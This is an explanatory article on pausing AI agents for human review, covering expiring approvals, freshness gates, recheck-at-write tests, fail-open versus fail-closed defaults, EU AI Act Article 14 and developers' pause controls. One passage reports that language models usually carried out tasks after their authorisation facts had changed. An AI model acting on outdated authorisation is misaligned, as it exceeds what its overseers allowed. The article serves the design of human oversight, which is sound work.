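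Pausing a database migration causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent is copying customer records from an old table to a new one and stops for approval halfway through. The company's website still saves changes to the old table, so the copies become outdated. At 20 changes a second, spread evenly over the customers, a ten-minute review leaves up to 6,000 outdated copies. Any program that already reads from the new table will use old customer details, such as previous addresses.

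Engineers can often avoid such states by reordering the work. If no program uses the new table until the agent has copied and compared every record, the migration can stop at any point and catch up later. The trading agent can ask for approval of both trades before it makes the first.

Delaying an action can cause harm even when the action itself is harmless. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a hospital assistant that drafts a reply about whether a patient should keep taking a drug after a possible side effect. If the hospital has checked too few cases of this kind, the system sends the draft for verification instead of releasing it. The draft can be held indefinitely, but the patient has to decide whether to take the next dose. The hospital therefore needs a time limit on the review and another way for the patient to get advice.

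### Hazards without a speed limit

The proved time bounds for physical systems depend on a limit on how fast a safety margin can fall. Software seldom has such a limit, because many of its conditions are either true or false. If an owner withdraws permission for a deployment, it becomes unauthorised instantly, even though the program and the server it would run on have not changed. No shrinking margin gives a warning beforehand, so the only sound bound is zero seconds, as it is when a child runs out from behind a van.

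Other people and programs act on the same data, and nobody has established how quickly they can make a held action unsafe. The agent may not notice their changes, because it often works from a copy that lags behind the original.

A few hazards have a known limit on how fast things can change. A disk with 300 GB free that can write at most 0.5 GB a second will take at least ten minutes to fill. An agent can also create a limit by locking a record so that no other program can change it, which a car can't do to the traffic around it. But other programs that need the record then have to wait. In the database tests in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026), a program that found a record locked gave up after 0.25 s. A lock therefore suits a quick final check before the action, but not a review that takes a minute.

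### How quickly approvals expire

An approval that was correct when the reviewer gave it can be wrong by the time the system uses it. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how often this happens in five simulated computer systems that adjust themselves while they run. One of them, DeltaIoT, changes the communication settings of a network of connected devices. An action in DeltaIoT counts as acceptable while packet loss, the share of messages lost, is at most 0.10.

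The researchers recorded runs of each system and used a fixed program to check each proposed action against the state at the time and against the state up to ten steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 48.4% of actions in DeltaIoT, the highest share, and 5.3% in a system that assigns jobs to servers, the lowest. These figures include actions that had become acceptable as well as those that had become unacceptable.

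The effect of a longer wait varied by system. In a simulated online marketplace that repairs itself, the share of verdicts that changed rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. In DeltaIoT and one other system, it was near 48% after one step and hardly moved after that. Two independent coin tosses differ half the time, so an old verdict in these two systems may be little better than a guess. A faster reviewer would help in the marketplace, but would hardly help in DeltaIoT unless it answered within the same step.

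An approval's age, like review latency, is measured from the observation. If a system acts every 0.25 s and a review takes 2 s in total, the approval is eight steps old when the system uses it. If a remote operator took 50 s, the approval would be 200 steps old, 20 times the longest age in the study.

### A rule for the life of an approval

Shraga and colleagues propose a gate that estimates how long each approval will last. It needs a single reading with a limit, such as packet loss. Let m be the distance from the reading to the limit, and let v be a smoothed average of how much the reading has recently changed per step. The gate estimates that the approval will last

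m/v steps

rounded down and capped at a fixed maximum. If the approval will be older than this when the system uses it, the system carries out a fallback action instead. After each step, the gate updates the average:

new v = 0.1 × (size of the latest change) + 0.9 × (old v)

If the packet-loss limit is 0.10, the current reading is 0.06 and the reading has recently changed by 0.005 per step, the margin is 0.04 and the approval lasts 0.04/0.005 = 8 steps. If the reading then jumps by 0.05 in one step, it reaches 0.11, which is over the limit, and the approval is invalid after one step instead of eight.

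The average is also slow to reflect a jump that has already happened. Suppose v was 0.005 and the reading has just risen from 0.01 to 0.06, leaving a margin of 0.04. The new average is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0095, so the gate still allows four steps, although a second jump of the same size would exceed the limit immediately. The rule is therefore a heuristic and not a certificate, as Shraga and colleagues acknowledge. It would be sound if v were a proven upper bound on the change per step, but with a bound of 0.05, the margin would not cover even one step.

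In the simulations, the gate still prevented most expired approvals. The next table shows the share of initially correct approvals that were wrong eight steps later. The third column is for a gate that uses only recent changes, not the distance to the limit.

| Simulated system | No gate | Recent changes only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT, network of devices | 24.0% | 23.9% | 0% |
| SimTune, tuning of a cloud simulator | 24.7% | 24.0% | 0% |
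| mRUBiS, self-repairing marketplace | 13.8% | 8.9% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH, choice of image-recognition model | 6.8% | 6.7% | 0% |
| SimDex, assignment of jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% |

A gate that used only the distance to the limit had no expired approvals in any system. However, these rates count only the approvals that a gate lets through, so a gate that refused nearly everything would also do well. Shraga and colleagues therefore measured how much each gate disrupts the task by comparing rewards in DeltaIoT, where a figure closer to zero is better. The average reward was −960 both without a gate and with the full gate, −1,050 with the distance-only gate, and −1,200 with a rule that rejected every approval over a fixed age.

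This suggests that the full gate was selective, at least in DeltaIoT. But the reward was no better with 0% expired approvals than with 24%, so the reward may not measure the harm from expired approvals. The researchers did not compare rewards in the other four systems.

The approvals in this experiment came from the checking program, and Shraga and colleagues did not test the gate on approvals from a language model. In a separate audit, four language models judged actions in DeltaIoT. Depending on the model, 11.5% to 36.8% of the approved actions were unacceptable eight steps later. Some had been unacceptable from the start, so the audit does not separate wrong approvals from expired ones. The models were small (Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and two open models with at most about a billion parameters). A stronger judge would probably make fewer mistakes at the start, but its approvals could still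 expire.

The replay compares each action with the recorded run, but delaying or replacing the action could have changed what happened next. A step may also last longer in one system than in another, so the five rates don't show which system's approvals expire fastest in seconds.

A program that can read packet loss when it acts on an approval does not need to predict it. A fresh reading would detect the jump to 0.11, which the gate would miss. The estimate is more useful before a review starts, when it can show that an approval is unlikely to stay valid long enough to be worth requesting.

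### What a sound hold records

Shraga and colleagues call for a "freshness contract" that accompanies every approval. Its parts are easiest to see in an example. Suppose an agent wants to promote a data snapshot, which means making it the version that everyone uses:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| State checked | Version 17 at 14:00: the snapshot has passed validation, and policy allows its promotion |
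| Action | Promote this snapshot once |
| Expiry time | 14:15 |
| Recheck before execution | The database confirms the conditions as it makes the change |
| Justified default | Keep the old snapshot in use, because its data are older but still correct |

The expiry time limits how long the system relies on conditions that nobody thought to list. The owner usually has to set this time by judgement.

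Zheng and colleagues compared different tests for the recheck on 16 operations, including migrating a database, deleting a file and granting someone access. In each trial, another program could change the data just before the agent's write. Some changes, such as a failed validation, made the action unsafe, while others, such as a new entry in an audit record, were harmless.

| The write goes ahead only if | Share of harmless changes that blocked it | Actions completed safely |
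|---|---|---|
| nothing in the whole system has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| the record's version number is the same | 80% | 38.1% |
| the conditions for the action still hold | 0% | 74.4% |

None of the three tests let through an unsafe write when the danger was among the listed conditions. The researchers deliberately created the conflicts, so the percentages do not predict everyday results, but they do show why a hold should list the conditions for the action and not just a version number. If the hold relied on the version number alone, harmless changes during a long review would often waste the reviewer's work.

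However, the list of conditions has to be complete. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions did not cover, the third test missed all five. Completeness matters most when the reviewer's judgement depends on meaning. For example, if a manager approves a discount because a customer is about to leave, a program can recheck the price, but it can't recheck the reason unless the reason is recorded in a form the program can look up.

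The software must also recheck the conditions as part of the write itself. When it checked first and then wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check, because the experiment was designed so that every change happened between the two steps. The combined check and write took a median of 0.19 ms, which is negligible compared with the time any review takes.

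Santos-Grueiro adds that all the evidence must belong to the same approval. Suppose a manager approved a change to version 7 of a support ticket, but the ticket is now at version 8. The manager also approved a change to version 8, then withdrew that approval. The first approval is still in force and the second names the current version, but no approval in force covers version 8. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the service that makes the change refuses unless it finds one complete approval. That approval must name the exact action, its facts must still be true, and any earlier steps it depends on must be finished.

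The service has to check this because the agent might not. Santos-Grueiro gave five language models tasks with an explicit rule about authorisation and then changed the facts. Without a notice of the change, all five usually completed the task anyway, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. Three of the five almost always respected a timely notice.

### When the reviewer does not answer

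When a review times out, a system that fails closed withholds the action, and one that fails open carries it out without approval. Failing closed is the usual choice for software agents. In an example policy from Malomgré and Simoens, the system fails closed or halts whenever its automatic safety check is too uncertain, and sends the case for an audit.

The choice depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a timed-out action is harmful, H the loss if the system carries out a harmful action, and B the loss if it withholds a harmless one. Failing open has the lower expected loss only if

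pH < (1 − p)B, so p < B/(B + H)

If a harmful action costs €10,000 and withholding a harmless one costs €100, failing open is better only when p, the share of timed-out actions that are harmful, is below about 1%. The designer should estimate p from actions that timed out, since difficult cases may both take longer to review and be more dangerous. The formula also assumes that losses can be measured in money and averaged over many cases, so an action that could destroy the company should fail closed even if p is tiny.

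Failing open also removes checks when the most actions are awaiting review, because a longer queue makes more requests time out. If the system fails closed, the backlog delays actions instead of letting them through unreviewed.

But failing closed is safe only if the held state is safe. Shraga and colleagues warn that "a no-op or held action is not inherently safe". For work that is half done, the best default is often a third action that someone has approved in advance:

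| Held action | If it fails closed | If it fails open | Prepared default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | The draft stays unsent | The email goes out unreviewed | Keep the draft |
| Second half of a migration | Copies become outdated | The agent copies the rest unreviewed | Return every program to the old table |
| Trade that limits a risk | The owner stays exposed | The trade goes ahead at the new price | Sell part of the position within agreed limits |

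A prepared default is the software counterpart of a backup policy, and it also has a recoverable set, the states from which it still works. For example, an agent moving orders to a new database table can return to the old table only while that table still exists and contains every change. Once new orders are saved only in the new table, going back would lose them. The agent therefore has to request approval before this point, early enough for the rollback to finish if no answer comes.

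A good default can also let the task continue. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, coding agents had separate permissions to publish a program to its live site and to a staging site for trials. The researchers withdrew the live-site permission without telling the agents, and the service refused to publish there. In 11 of 12 cases, the agents published to the staging site instead, which their instructions named as the alternative.

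Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, treats a timeout differently from a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second AI agent reviews certain actions, and if the review takes too long, Codex is told that the timeout alone does not prove the action unsafe. This distinction is useful because the same request may succeed later after a timeout, while after a refusal the agent should look for another way. OpenAI reports that a refusal comes with a reason and that, in internal use, Codex then found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. After repeated refusals, the system stops the run.

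A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer also checks the retry. This limits what an approval can cover, much as the snapshot record above does.

Whatever the default, a pause must suspend every effect that depends on the action under review.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The current text of the EU AI Act's human oversight rule, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to intervene or to interrupt the system through a stop button or similar procedure that "allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate", so its strictness depends on the system.

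The wording fits the problem of half-finished work, because a button that merely ended the migration agent's program would halt it, but hardly in a safe state. However, the article does not define a safe state, set a deadline for reaching one, or provide a general default for when a reviewer does not answer. A designer could comply by providing a button that someone must press, and the system would still need its own timeout.

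Article 14 does require something close to failing closed in one case, when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The organisation using the system may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law.

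None of this applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the EU's amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, only days before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets these new dates for Article 14:

| High-risk systems | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
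| AI in products under listed EU safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

A system on the market before its compliance date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Commission must add corresponding requirements for machinery to the separate machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding or shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its owner may never have to meet Article 14.

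### What developers' documents say about pausing

Developers have published their own rules for pausing agents. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) review them in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, an international agreement on priorities for AI safety research. They conclude that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must not be able to interfere. The controls should therefore run outside the agent's reasoning.

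The companies' tools differ in what a reviewer can do during a pause. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets the reviewer approve, edit or reject each step. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, also lets the reviewer redirect it mid-task. Redirecting can be safer than stopping when the agent is halfway through a task, because the reviewer can tell it to finish a rollback first.

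Bengio and colleagues find that these designs share the principle that an agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Silence never counts as approval, which rules out failing open, but the pause can last indefinitely. An indefinite pause is acceptable for a draft but not for an open trading position.

Several of the documents emphasise undoing actions more than stopping them. Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions into bundles that can each be reversed as a unit. If the migration agent treated each batch of 1,000 records as a bundle, it would always have a consistent state to return to. Singapore's guidance for agents calls for human approval for irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and unusual behaviour, and when a limit set by the user is reached. IBM proposes graded responses that escalate from slowing the agent's tool use to shutting it down irreversibly.

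A developer can also pause a whole model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access after adding new tests, monitoring of the agent's whole sequence of actions, and more control for users. Such a pause can last for weeks and may interrupt many tasks at once, so each task needs a state it can stay in that long.
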